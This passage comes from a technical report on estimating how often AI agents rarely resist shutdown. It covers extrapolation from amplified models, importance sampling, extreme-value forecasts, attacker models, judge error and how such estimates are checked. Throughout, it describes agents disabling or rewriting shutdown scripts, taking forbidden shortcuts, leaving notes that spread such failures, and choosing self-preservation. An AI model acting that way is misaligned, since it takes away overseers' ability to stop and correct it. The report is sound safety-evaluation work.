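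The program next looks for a value of k at which failures are common but the trend is still straight. It measures the KL divergence of the amplified model from the earlier checkpoint at many values of k, which doesn't require judging any outputs. If amplification changed only how often the model failed, this divergence would depend only on the failure rate and would level off once every output was a failure, at 8.5 nats for an original rate of 1 in 5,000. The program uses the level at which the measured divergence flattens to convert each divergence into a rough failure rate, then finds the last stretch where the logarithm of that rate rises steadily. Amplification also changes which failures the model produces, so Reichherzer and colleagues use the rough rates only to decide where to measure.

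The program then draws one batch of 1,024 outputs at the upper end of that stretch and has them judged. The share of failures gives one point on the trend. The slope comes from the token probabilities of the same failures. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing texts, so

slope of ln(failure rate) = average, over failures, of the slope of ln(probability of that text)

For a single text, the slope is the sum over its tokens of d minus the average d of all the tokens the model could have written at that position. Both checkpoints' probabilities are already available from sampling, so this takes no further runs. The estimate at a distance Δ along the path is

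estimate = measured rate × exp(−slope × Δ)

For example, if 12% of outputs fail at a setting 4 units from the target and the slope is 1.6, the estimate is 0.12 × exp(−6.4), or about 1 in 5,000. A slope 10% too low would make the estimate nearly twice as high.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts, and the true rates were as low as a few in 100,000. Of the 41, 29 were for short code expressions and 12 were for complete functions from CWEval, a benchmark of secure programming. This agreement is much better evidence than a ranking score, although some pairs of estimates came from the same batch, so there were fewer than 41 independent tests. Some direct counts were also rough. The smallest contained five failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the measured rate to 2.3 times it.

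Calculating the slope from one batch also worked better than fitting a line to several. With the same number of judged outputs, a line fitted through four settings had a median error of a factor of 2.1 on 32 of the short-expression targets, compared with a factor of 1.35 for ALE. The line fit was similar to Pernice and Aranguri's method, so that method can give usable rates, at least for short code.

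### Saturation and curvature

A failure rate can't exceed 1, so its logarithm levels off as failures become common. A slope measured too close to that limit is too shallow, so the extrapolated rate is too high.

In the two-token example, this bias grows quickly as the measured failure rate rises. The log-odds there are exactly linear, and the true rate is 0.02%. If the developer measures the slope of the log rate where 2% of outputs fail, the estimate is 8% too high. The estimate is about twice the true rate where 12% fail, and 35 times the true rate where half fail. Using the log-odds instead of the log rate would remove the bias in this example, but not in general.

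Reichherzer and colleagues encountered this problem on one CWEval task, where 68% of the amplified outputs failed. Extrapolation would have overestimated the two checkpoints' rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails, and the task is not among the 41 results. They added this rule after seeing the direct count for one of the checkpoints, so the task is not an independent test of it.

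The trend can also bend even far from saturation. If the slope changes by at most C per unit, extrapolating over a distance Δ can put the line off by up to CΔ²/2 on the logarithmic scale. With C = 0.1, that is a factor of about 2.2 at a distance of 4 units and about 25 at 8 units. The developer can use the amplified batch to estimate the bend only within the measured range, not between that range and the target.

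### When amplification produces the wrong failures

To check the extrapolation, ALE also reweights its amplified failures by importance sampling. This check needs good coverage. Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage as the share of the target's own failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures, and they could measure it only because they had direct counts. The table gives six of the 12 CWEval results. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match.

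| Task and checkpoint | Direct rate (failures) | Extrapolated | Reweighted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 1.2 in 10,000 (21) | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| YAML files, step 8 | 1.0 in 10,000 (5) | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| YAML files, step 9 | 0.8 in 10,000 (8) | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Signed tokens, later | 11 in 10,000 (23) | 1.26 | 4.56 | 61% |
| Encryption, earlier | 39 in 10,000 (20) | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
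| Text patterns, later | 1.9 in 10,000 (29) | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

For the later encryption checkpoint, the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the direct count, because none of the 21 failures in that count matched a program from the amplified samples. For the earlier checkpoint, coverage was 90% and reweighting was fairly accurate, while extrapolation gave an estimate five times too high.

The 1.31 is less impressive than it looks because both encryption rows come from the same batch and the same extrapolated line. The scan had found no steady stretch, so a fallback rule chose a setting at which 30% of outputs failed. Saturation probably made the slope too shallow at that setting, which would explain why the line was five times too high at the earlier checkpoint. Between the two checkpoints, the line fell by a factor of about 125 while the real rate fell by a factor of only about 33, which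 cancelled most of the earlier error.

The real rate probably fell more slowly because training had nearly eliminated the failures that amplification brings back but left others in place. The YAML task shows this more clearly. Reichherzer and colleagues trained the model to use a safe function for loading files, and amplification was meant to bring back the unsafe one. In all 13 failures counted at steps 8 and 9, the program used the safe function but failed the security test because it didn't handle one kind of error. These failures don't show that the program would load a malicious file unsafely.

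This is a general problem for methods that reverse safety training. The failures still present in a deployed model are disproportionately those that the training did not remove, and reversing the training may do little to make them more common. The developer could at least recognize a problem from a large gap between the extrapolated and reweighted estimates, such as the hundredfold gap for the later encryption checkpoint. But the developer could not tell from the gap which estimate to trust, because that depends on coverage, which would be unknown.

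### Choosing a less corrigible model

To use these methods for corrigibility, a developer would need a second model that uses the same tokens and resists shutdown more often. An abliterated model is a doubtful choice. Removing refusals makes a model more likely to do what users ask, so an abliterated agent might refuse fewer stop requests than the original.

A more natural choice is a checkpoint from before the developer trained the agent to accept correction. But developers usually train many behaviours at once, so the earlier checkpoint might also be worse at using tools or planning. Amplifying the difference would exaggerate those weaknesses too, and the agent might break down before it reached the script. It would be better to use two checkpoints that differ only by a short period of corrigibility training.

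The developer could also train a copy of the agent to resist shutdown. Reichherzer and colleagues tried the equivalent for their timing failure, using three checkpoints trained to produce it and three trained to avoid it. The failure rate rose with KL divergence in roughly the same way for all six. This is encouraging, but the failure was a single kind of expression. An agent trained to resist shutdown might rarely produce the target's careless failures, which is also a problem with steering towards deliberate resistance.

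### Would the trend hold over 50,000 tokens?

Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their method would work for any pass-or-fail test, including one with many turns, but they tested it only on answers to single requests. ALE's tests used code of at most a few hundred tokens.

A longer run doesn't necessarily bend the trend. If an agent has 100 small chances to fail and each grows at the same rate along the path, the total chance of failure grows at that rate too, at least until failures become common. Failures with several stages are harder to extrapolate. In the earlier splitting example, the three stages have probabilities of 10%, 4% and 5%, so the true failure rate is 0.02%. If amplification raises the log-odds of all three stages by 3, the agent disables the script in 16% of runs, well below the 50% at which ALE gives no estimate. But the stages now have probabilities of 69%, 46% and 51%,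 so each is already levelling off. Extrapolating from there gives about 0.29%, more than 14 times the true rate. If the failure depended on a single choice, an estimate from the same 16% would be only 2.5 times too high.

ALE's scan is meant to avoid such settings, but it would probably not work on runs this long. As in the earlier steering example, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token would add up to 500 nats over a run. More frequent failures would account for at most about 8.5 of those nats, which the scan could not distinguish from the rest.

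The slope would also be very noisy, because it adds up contributions from every token, including those unrelated to the script. With the same 0.01 nats per token at k = 1, and tokens that vary independently, the slope from a single run would have a standard deviation of about 32. Averaging over 100 failures would reduce the slope's error to about 3.2, but extrapolating by one unit could still be wrong by a factor of more than 20. For a 50-token text, the same extrapolation would be off by about 10%. Amplifying only after step 400 would reduce the long run's extrapolation error from a factor of more than 20 to a factor of about 4.

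Fitting a line to counts at several settings avoids this noise because it uses only whether each run failed. It is probably better for agents, even though it was less accurate than ALE's slope on short code. Four settings with 256 runs each would take about 51 million tokens, with twice as much computation per token because both models have to process each run. A direct count with a relative error of 50% would take a billion tokens. The saving would be large if the line were straight all the way to the target, but no one has measured such a line for an agent that resists shutdown.

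## From tested tasks to the rate in deployment

The earlier methods mostly estimate a failure rate for one prompt or one starting state, but in deployment an agent works on many tasks. To get from these estimates to a failure rate in deployment, a developer has to know how the rate varies between tasks, how often operators assign each task, and whether runs affect one another.

### One task in a thousand

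Suppose operators assign 1,000 tasks equally often. On 999 of them, the agent disables its shutdown script in 1 run in 25,000. On the last one, perhaps a clean-up of the folder that holds the script, it does so in 16% of runs. Then

failure rate = (999 × 0.00004 + 0.16) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000, with about 80% of the failures coming from a single task.

A developer who picks 100 of these tasks at random has a 90% chance of missing the risky one. If that happens, the estimate is 1 in 25,000, five times too low, even if the measurement on every tested task is perfect. In the other 10% of cases, the estimate is about eight times too high. Running each task more times doesn't fix this. To have a 95% chance of including the risky task, the developer would have to test 950 of the 1,000.

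With a fixed number of direct runs, drawing a new task for each run is therefore best. Importance sampling can also use a new task for each run, because the task's probability cancels from the weight. But steering the agent only makes failures more common on the tasks it gets, and the risky task still comes up once in a thousand draws.

If operators assign the risky task three times as often, the overall rate rises to about 1 in 1,900 even if the model doesn't change. Replaying real usage, as Williams and colleagues did, samples tasks in their current proportions, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* notes that this approach loses resolution as failures become rare.

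### The same request in other words

Real rates can vary as much as in this example, even between rewordings of one request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how often models answered each version harmfully. The rates often differed by several orders of magnitude between versions. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the rewording that drew harmful answers most often raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 1 in 5,000 to 45%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

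The lowest of these figures are unchecked, and picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select one that is too high by chance. But direct sampling confirmed that the effect is large. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original request and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama, from 17% to 64% for Qwen and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

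Nobody has run this test on long agent tasks. The shutdown experiments described earlier suggest that agents are similarly sensitive to wording.

### Forecasting the riskiest tasks

The developer will probably never test some of the worst tasks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst untested queries are from the riskiest queries in a smaller test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For an agent, this would be the failure rate on one task.

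The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel, after converting each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score has no upper limit, so extrapolating it never produces a probability above 1. If the tail is Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to this relationship using the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to rarer queries. They chose the Gumbel by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

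Suppose the riskiest 1% of tested tasks have failure rates p above 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 0.1% have rates above 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p is 9.2 at the first threshold and 6.9 at the second, so it falls by a quarter when tasks become ten times rarer. Extrapolating this trend gives 5.2 for the riskiest 0.01% and 3.9 for the riskiest 0.001%. The forecast failure rate for the riskiest task in a deployment of 100,000 is therefore about 2%.

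Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a keyword in it. They also forecast the share of prompts for which this probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt gets one answer.

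A second set of tests is closer to corrigibility. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about power, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere. One question was whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for updates.

The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the tested queries instead of fitting a line to the top ten scores.

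| Forecast | Fit to the top ten | Fit to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with a keyword probability above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the rest missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Forecasting too high is the safer error for a developer, and the fit to the top ten was too low in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the fit to all queries.

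The very small errors for misaligned choices partly reflect how common those choices already were. When no system prompt in the test made the misaligned option the more likely one, the error in the highest probability was 0.19, or a factor of about 1.5. That is still good, but the model only had to pick one of two written answers. Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not match its behaviour on open-ended prompts. The test is even less like an agent acting after 400 steps.

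### Why the forecast could miss an agent's worst task

The line assumes that the riskiest tasks are an extreme version of the other risky ones, which is false in the example with 1,000 tasks. If a test left out the risky task, its ten highest failure rates would all be 1 in 25,000, and nothing in them would indicate that the agent fails 16% of the time on another task. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their deployments were less than a thousand times larger than their tests.

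The rates are also hard to measure for agents. Suppose every one of 1,000 tasks has a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, and the developer runs each task 250 times, using 12.5 billion tokens in total. About 49 tasks would fail at least once, and one or two of those would fail twice. The ten highest measured rates would be 0.4% or 0.8%, at least 20 times too high, and the fitted line would extend this noise to even higher rates. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries unlikely to be among the riskiest, or using importance sampling to measure the probabilities.

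Extrapolation does have a safety advantage. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which applies extreme-value forecasts to agents that are not language models, points out that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during testing. That could be dangerous if the failures are severe. Its approach is to train agents so that a small set of new tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case in deployment.

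Angell and colleagues supply the importance sampling that Jones and colleagues suggested, though they forecast risk differently. They say that their estimates can predict both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. For the average, a developer can simply take the mean of the estimated rates. For the worst case, let F be the share of tested queries with a rate no higher than some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

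1 − Fⁿ

Angell and colleagues mention extreme-value theory as the framework, but they take F directly from the test and don't fit a tail. The formula therefore can't predict anything worse than the riskiest tested task. If 100 tested tasks all fall below the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. By the rule of three, up to 3% of tasks could still exceed the threshold. If 3% did, a deployment of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly include one.

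Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 reworded requests, used 30% to forecast the worst case in the other 70%, and found that the forecasts agreed well with the results at different thresholds. But the random split put versions of the same request on both sides. Each request had 25 versions, so the chance that a given request had none in the smaller set was about 1 in 7,500. A harder test would keep all versions of a request on the same side. Developers should likewise keep related agent tasks together when checking a forecast.

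### A population with some attackers

Deployment rates also depend on who uses the model. *SCARCE* assumes that a share η of users are attackers, and that everyone else contributes essentially no violations of the model's safety policy. The violation rate at turn t of a conversation is then

rate at turn t ≈ η × (violation rate at turn t under attack)

If attacks succeed 10% of the time and 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker, the rate is 1 in 10,000.

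The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B as the target. A second model attacked it over 20 turns, revising its prompt each time, and Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the answers. SCARCE measures closeness to failure using the judge's internal activations. It compresses them to 64 numbers and scores each answer by its position along the direction in which the answers vary most. It then applies a form of splitting, raising the threshold in stages so that about a tenth of the samples pass each stage.

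A high score does not always mean a violation, so SCARCE corrects the result with labelled examples:

violation rate = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score high. Multiplying the first two terms gives the probability of a high-scoring violation, and dividing by recall adds back the violations with low scores.

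Over five turns and values of η from 0.1% to 10%, the estimates differed from direct counts by 2.6% on average. The counts were uncertain by about 28%, so the agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate to 2.6%. Changing η doesn't test the assumed population either, because the direct counts come from the attacks alone and the researchers multiplied them by the same η. For a second style of attack, the error was 2.9% after the researchers remeasured precision and recall, but about 42% with the old values. A developer with enough labelled failures to remeasure precision and recall for each new distribution could often count the failures directly instead.

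A small η also makes the estimate sensitive to harmless answers that happen to score high. At η = 0.1%, ordinary users outnumber attackers by about 1,000 to 1, so answers to ordinary users double the estimate even if they pass the threshold only a thousandth as often as answers to attackers.

The assumption that ordinary users' runs produce no failures is a bigger problem for corrigibility. If the agent disables its script in 1 in 5,000 ordinary runs, those runs add twice as many failures as the attackers in the example above, and the formula omits all of them.

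The share of runs that contain a violation depends on both the rate per turn and how often the same run fails more than once. If each of 20 turns has a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 runs contain a violation. The lower figure applies if the same runs fail at every turn, and the higher one if no run fails twice. For the same reason, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* that developers should model how risk passes between an agent's steps instead of checking each step separately.

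### From one run to a fleet

Once a developer has estimated the failure rate for the real mix of tasks and users, they can multiply it by the number of runs to get the expected number of failures. At a rate of 1 failure in 5,000 runs, an operator with 1,000 runs a day should expect 0.2 failures a day, or 6 in 30 days. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 18% for one day and 99.8% for 30 days.

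When runs depend on one another, the expected number of failures stays the same, as long as the rate is right for deployment conditions, but the chance of at least one failure can be very different. Suppose all the runs share a system prompt, and on one day in 100 a faulty version of it raises the failure rate from zero to 2%. The average rate is still 1 in 5,000, but about 20 failures occur on each faulty day, and the chance of at least one in 30 days is only 26%. A developer who tested the agent on an ordinary day would see no failures, however many runs they made.

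*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this structure for attacks on chat models. Outputs are independent only for a given hidden state, such as the prompt, so the chance that all of them are safe must be calculated for each state and then averaged. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to model how success rates vary between queries. Extrapolating from one attempt to many can be badly wrong if it ignores this variation. In the example with 1,000 tasks, 10,000 runs have an 86% chance of containing a failure if each run uses a freshly drawn task, but only a 33% chance if they all use the same randomly drawn task.

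Shared tools can have the same effect as a shared prompt. In experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took forbidden shortcuts about nine times as often when the official route was blocked. If thousands of agents rely on one service and it goes down, they all lose the official route at once.

When agents influence one another, as they did in AISI's July evaluation, even the expected number can be wrong, because the rate measured in isolation no longer applies. Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average, for instance because an agent leaves a note explaining how to disable the script. The expected total is then

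(failures that start on their own) / (1 − m)

provided m is below 1. With m = 0.5 the total doubles, and with m = 0.9 it is ten times as high. At 1 or above, failures can keep spreading until something stops them. There seems to be no published measurement of m for corrigibility failures, and tests that run each agent alone in a fresh sandbox cannot provide one.

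## How estimates are checked against known rates

Each estimator described so far depends on an assumption, such as good coverage or a straight trend, that a developer cannot fully test with the estimator's own samples. The developer can test the assumption by applying the estimator to a failure whose rate is already known from an independent source, and comparing the estimate with this reference rate. The test is reliable only if the reference rate, the measure of error and the judge are reliable.

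### Reference rates from direct counts

A large direct count is the simplest reference. It can use the same agent, tools and run length as the estimate, so it comes closest to the real problem, but the failure has to be common enough to count. At a failure rate of 1 in 50, 5,000 runs contain about 100 failures, give the rate to within about 10%, and use 250 million tokens. Some corrigibility failures are this common, as the ShutdownMod results for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench show. But a failure that happens once in 5,000 runs may have different causes from one that happens once in 50, so an estimator that works for the common failure could still miss much of the rarer one.

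Even very large samples give noisy rates for the rarest events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that an event with a 1 in a billion probability would occur only about four times in Wu and Hilton's samples, which gives a standard error of 48%. Checked against such a count, even a perfect estimator would typically appear to be wrong by about half.

### Rates calculated from token probabilities

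For some events, the model's own token probabilities give a far more precise reference. Yang and colleagues use this for the event that a chosen word, v, appears somewhere in a short text. If v appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one position, so

P(v appears) = sum over positions of P(v appears there for the first time)

Suppose the model has written some text without v. The chance that the next token is v is then p(v | text so far), which the model computes anyway in order to sample the token. There is no need to wait for the model to draw v. Each ordinary output contributes

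p(v | text before token 1) + p(v | text before token 2) + …

and the sum stops once v has appeared. If v had probabilities of 2, 5 and 1 in a million at the three positions of a three-token text, that text would contribute 8 in a million, even though v never appeared in it. The average contribution over many outputs is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Yang and colleagues call this the first-hit decomposition. It adds up the same step-by-step hazards that make up the failure rate of an agent's run.

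The method estimated a rate of 4 in a billion, with a standard error of 0.74%, from about a million 50-token outputs of GPT-2 Small. A direct count of the word in the same outputs would almost certainly have been zero. They also provide a reference rate for every other word in the vocabulary.

The advantage shrinks when the event needs several words, because an output contributes to the estimate only after all but the last of them have appeared. For the rarest three-word events, 512,000 outputs gave standard errors of 7% and 9%, whereas direct counting would have given about 125% and 72%.

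Suppose a single token decided, at each of the last 100 steps of a run, whether an agent disabled its shutdown script, and always had a 2 in a million chance of being the wrong one. Adding up these probabilities would give 0.0002 for every run, so one run would give the exact rate. But an agent that reasons before acting may already have decided by the time it writes the command. The command would then be nearly certain in 1 run in 5,000 and nearly impossible in the others, so adding up its probabilities would be no better than counting failures.

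Word events, in which a particular word appears in the output, test whether an estimator correctly calculates the probabilities of rare outputs, including the products of many token probabilities, but not whether it finds the various chains of decisions that lead an agent to resist shutdown. A program can check exactly whether a word appears, so there is no judge error. Yang and colleagues chose such events partly because a precise reference rate for failures defined by a language-model judge would take too much computation.

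### Agents built to fail at a known rate

A developer could also plant a failure in long runs at a known rate. The rate is easier to control from outside the model than through training, because a model trained on data in which 1 run in 5,000 contains the failure would not reproduce that frequency exactly. Before each run, the harness could randomly assign the run, with probability 1 in 2,500, to a second agent trained to disable the script. If that agent disables it in half of 400 separate runs, the planted failure rate is 1 in 5,000, known to within about 5%. The 400 runs take 20 million tokens, while measuring the rate as precisely by direct counting would take 100 billion.

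The ordinary agent may fail too, which would add an unknown amount to the total. The developer could avoid this by planting a failure that is easy to recognise, such as one that leaves a particular comment in the script, and estimating the rate of that failure alone.

The runs in this test have the right length, tools and rarity of failure, but the cause of the failures is artificial. The second agent may already behave differently at the first step, whereas a natural late failure might follow from a lost instruction or a blocked route after 40,000 tokens of ordinary work. An estimator that misses the planted failures has a serious problem, but one that finds them may still miss natural failures. No test of this kind seems to have been published for rare shutdown resistance.

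### When the worst errors are missing from the test

To see how reliable an estimator is, a developer has to repeat the whole estimate many times and compare the results with the reference. A common summary is the relative mean squared error, which is the average of

(estimate / true rate − 1)²

An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, the largest possible for an underestimate. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 81, and one 100 times too high has an error of 9,801. The average error can therefore depend almost entirely on overestimates that are too rare to show up in the test.

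In the earlier example with two routes to the same failure, nearly every batch of 500 runs gave half the true rate, and about 1 in 200 gave 100 times the true rate. The proposal's relative mean squared error is about 50, compared with 10 for direct counting with 500 runs, so it is five times worse by this measure. But a test with 100 batches has a 61% chance of containing none of the large overestimates. The measured error would then be 0.25, and the developer would probably conclude that the proposal was 40 times better than direct counting.

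Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in their own results. For one word with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet that word showed the largest improvement over direct sampling, measured by relative mean squared error.

They instead measure how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the truth:

log error = |log₁₀(estimate / true rate)|

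An estimate ten times too high or ten times too low has a log error of 1, and an estimate of zero has an infinite log error. Yang and colleagues report the 95th percentile of this error over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. With only 128 outputs per estimate, their trained proposals reached an average value of 1.17, or a factor of about 15, across 60 word events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

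This measure is much more stable, but it ignores how bad the worst 5% of estimates are. For the two-route proposal it would be 0.3, because nearly every batch is wrong by a factor of two. That figure describes a typical batch correctly but doesn't reflect the occasional hundredfold overestimate. A tolerance of a factor of ten is also loose for planning. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, estimates from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 would pass. An operator with 10,000 runs a day would expect one failure every five days based on the lowest of these estimates and 20 failures a day based on the highest.

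### A loss that can treat underestimates as worse

For shutdown resistance, an underestimate is usually the more dangerous mistake. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a measure called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which lets the evaluator decide how much worse it is. If q is the true rate and e the estimate, the loss is

∫ from q to e of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

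The loss is an integral over every rate t between the true rate and the estimate. The integrand is the distance between t and the true rate, multiplied by a weight that grows as t approaches zero. The loss is zero only when the estimate equals the true rate.

The number α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give about the same loss, and above 1.5 the underestimate gives a larger one. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. To compare events of different rarity, the evaluator multiplies each loss by q^(α − 2 − γ). With γ at zero, a tenfold error gives about the same loss however rare the event is, and a larger γ gives more weight to the rarest events.

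The table compares the measures. The last two columns leave out the shift and set γ to zero.

| Estimate | Relative squared error | Log error | Bregman loss, α = 1.5 | Bregman loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 9,801 | 2 | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 0.98 | 2 | 16.2 | 94.4 |

The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on the shift ε. With α = 1.5 and the ε used in the main comparison, the penalty is about 30 when the true rate is 1 in a billion and about 3,400 when it is 1 in 100,000. The scores of methods that often return zero therefore partly reflect the choice of ε.

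### Splitting applied to activations

The same paper introduces an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), and uses the new loss to compare it with older estimators. It again uses Wu and Hilton's problem, with random inputs and one target token. Whether the model ranks that token first depends only on the activations just before the logits, so GA-AMLS searches among possible activations instead of possible texts.

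The method first records activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs. It rescales them so that the dimensions have similar spreads, and assumes that each dimension follows a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails. An activation's score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event happens when the score reaches zero.

The program then applies splitting to 2,000 activations, setting each threshold so that about 40% of them pass. Copies of an activation would otherwise stay identical, so the program moves each one by many small random steps. It rejects any step that would take the score below the threshold, and uses the assumed distribution to keep the activations plausible. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

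The main competitor, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), is one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. MHIS and ITGIS are Wu and Hilton's two versions of importance sampling. The table gives average losses over eight kinds of input for models with one, two and four layers, where lower is better.

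| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 857 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |

The ranking of methods depends on the loss. GA-AMLS does best on two of the three models when the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and the third is nearly a tie. QLD does best on all three when the loss penalizes underestimates more, because it tends to err in the safer direction by estimating too high.

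The near tie in the averages on the two-layer model comes from one kind of input, hex, on which GA-AMLS did very badly. Without hex, that model's averages would be about 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. When the researchers left out the tokens with the noisiest reference rates, GA-AMLS no longer had a consistent lead at α = 1.5, but it kept its lead when they gave the rarest tokens more weight.

Both versions of importance sampling come last or nearly last in every column, whereas Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate on average than extrapolation. One reason may be that Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known rates, partly to get rid of estimates of zero. A developer who doesn't know the failure rate could not make that adjustment. The newer comparison also corrected a bug in the QLD code.

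GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per estimate, and its accuracy depends heavily on the assumed distribution. In a small test on hex inputs, its estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 8% of the tokens with the standard setting and for 92% with an ordinary bell curve. It can also reach activations that no text would produce. All the evidence comes from single tokens in models of up to four layers, so GA-AMLS is a long way from estimating the failure rate of an agent's run. At most, a similar method might one day estimate the chance of a bad choice at a single decision.

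### Errors by the judge

If a judge catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of the clean runs, a true failure rate of 0.02% appears as

0.02% + 0.1% × 0.9998 ≈ 0.12%

or six times the true rate. If the developer knows the judge's error rates, they can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags. With the numbers above, the formula recovers the 0.02% failure rate. In practice, it is almost useless here because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the developer tested the judge on 20,000 clean runs and got about 20 false alarms, the estimated false-positive rate would be 0.1%, give or take 0.022 percentage points. That uncertainty is larger than the failure rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the failure rate would take 2.5 million clean runs, five times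 as many runs as the direct count needs.

Having people check the flagged runs is much better than correcting for false alarms with a formula. In 500,000 runs, the judge would flag about 600, of which 100 would be real failures. Reading 600 transcripts is a lot of work but feasible, and it removes the false alarms directly.

Missed failures are harder to find. If the judge missed another 100 failures in those runs, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would have only an 18% chance of containing at least one. A developer can improve the odds by checking more of the runs that the judge nearly flagged, as long as they weight each sampled run by the inverse of its chance of selection. They can also test the judge on transcripts with known failures, but failures produced by steering the model or instructing it to fail may be easier to spot than natural ones.

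The judge's error rates may also differ between models. A judge that works well on the target model may flag more clean runs from a steered agent whose writing has become odd. For reweighted estimates, the developer should check the flagged runs with the largest weights first, because false alarms among them distort the estimate most.

A simple alternative to reading transcripts is for the harness to execute the shutdown script on a copy of the environment at the end of each run and check whether the agent's process stops. This would catch an agent that rewrote the script, changed its permissions or deleted it by mistake, but would miss one that disabled the script and later restored it.

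Even when we know that a shutdown script failed, we may not know why. If the agent writes that the script would stop it from finishing and then edits the file, the case is clear. Without that statement, the same edit could be careless tidying. An estimate of how often agents *deliberately* resist shutdown therefore depends on reasons that the transcript may not contain. The definition used here covers any action that undermines shutdown, so it includes careless edits. A developer who cares about intent could also report a second, lower rate for runs with a stated motive, though this would miss motives the agent did not write down.

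The choice of rule can matter a great deal. In ShutdownMod, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate more than tripled when every failure to stop counted. The kind of behaviour matters too. Audits confirmed nearly all the forbidden shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded, but few of the answers that Biroli's judge model flagged as harmful. The tasks were very different, but the contrast fits the idea that concrete actions are easier to judge than the overall character of a text.

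### Bounds that hold for certain

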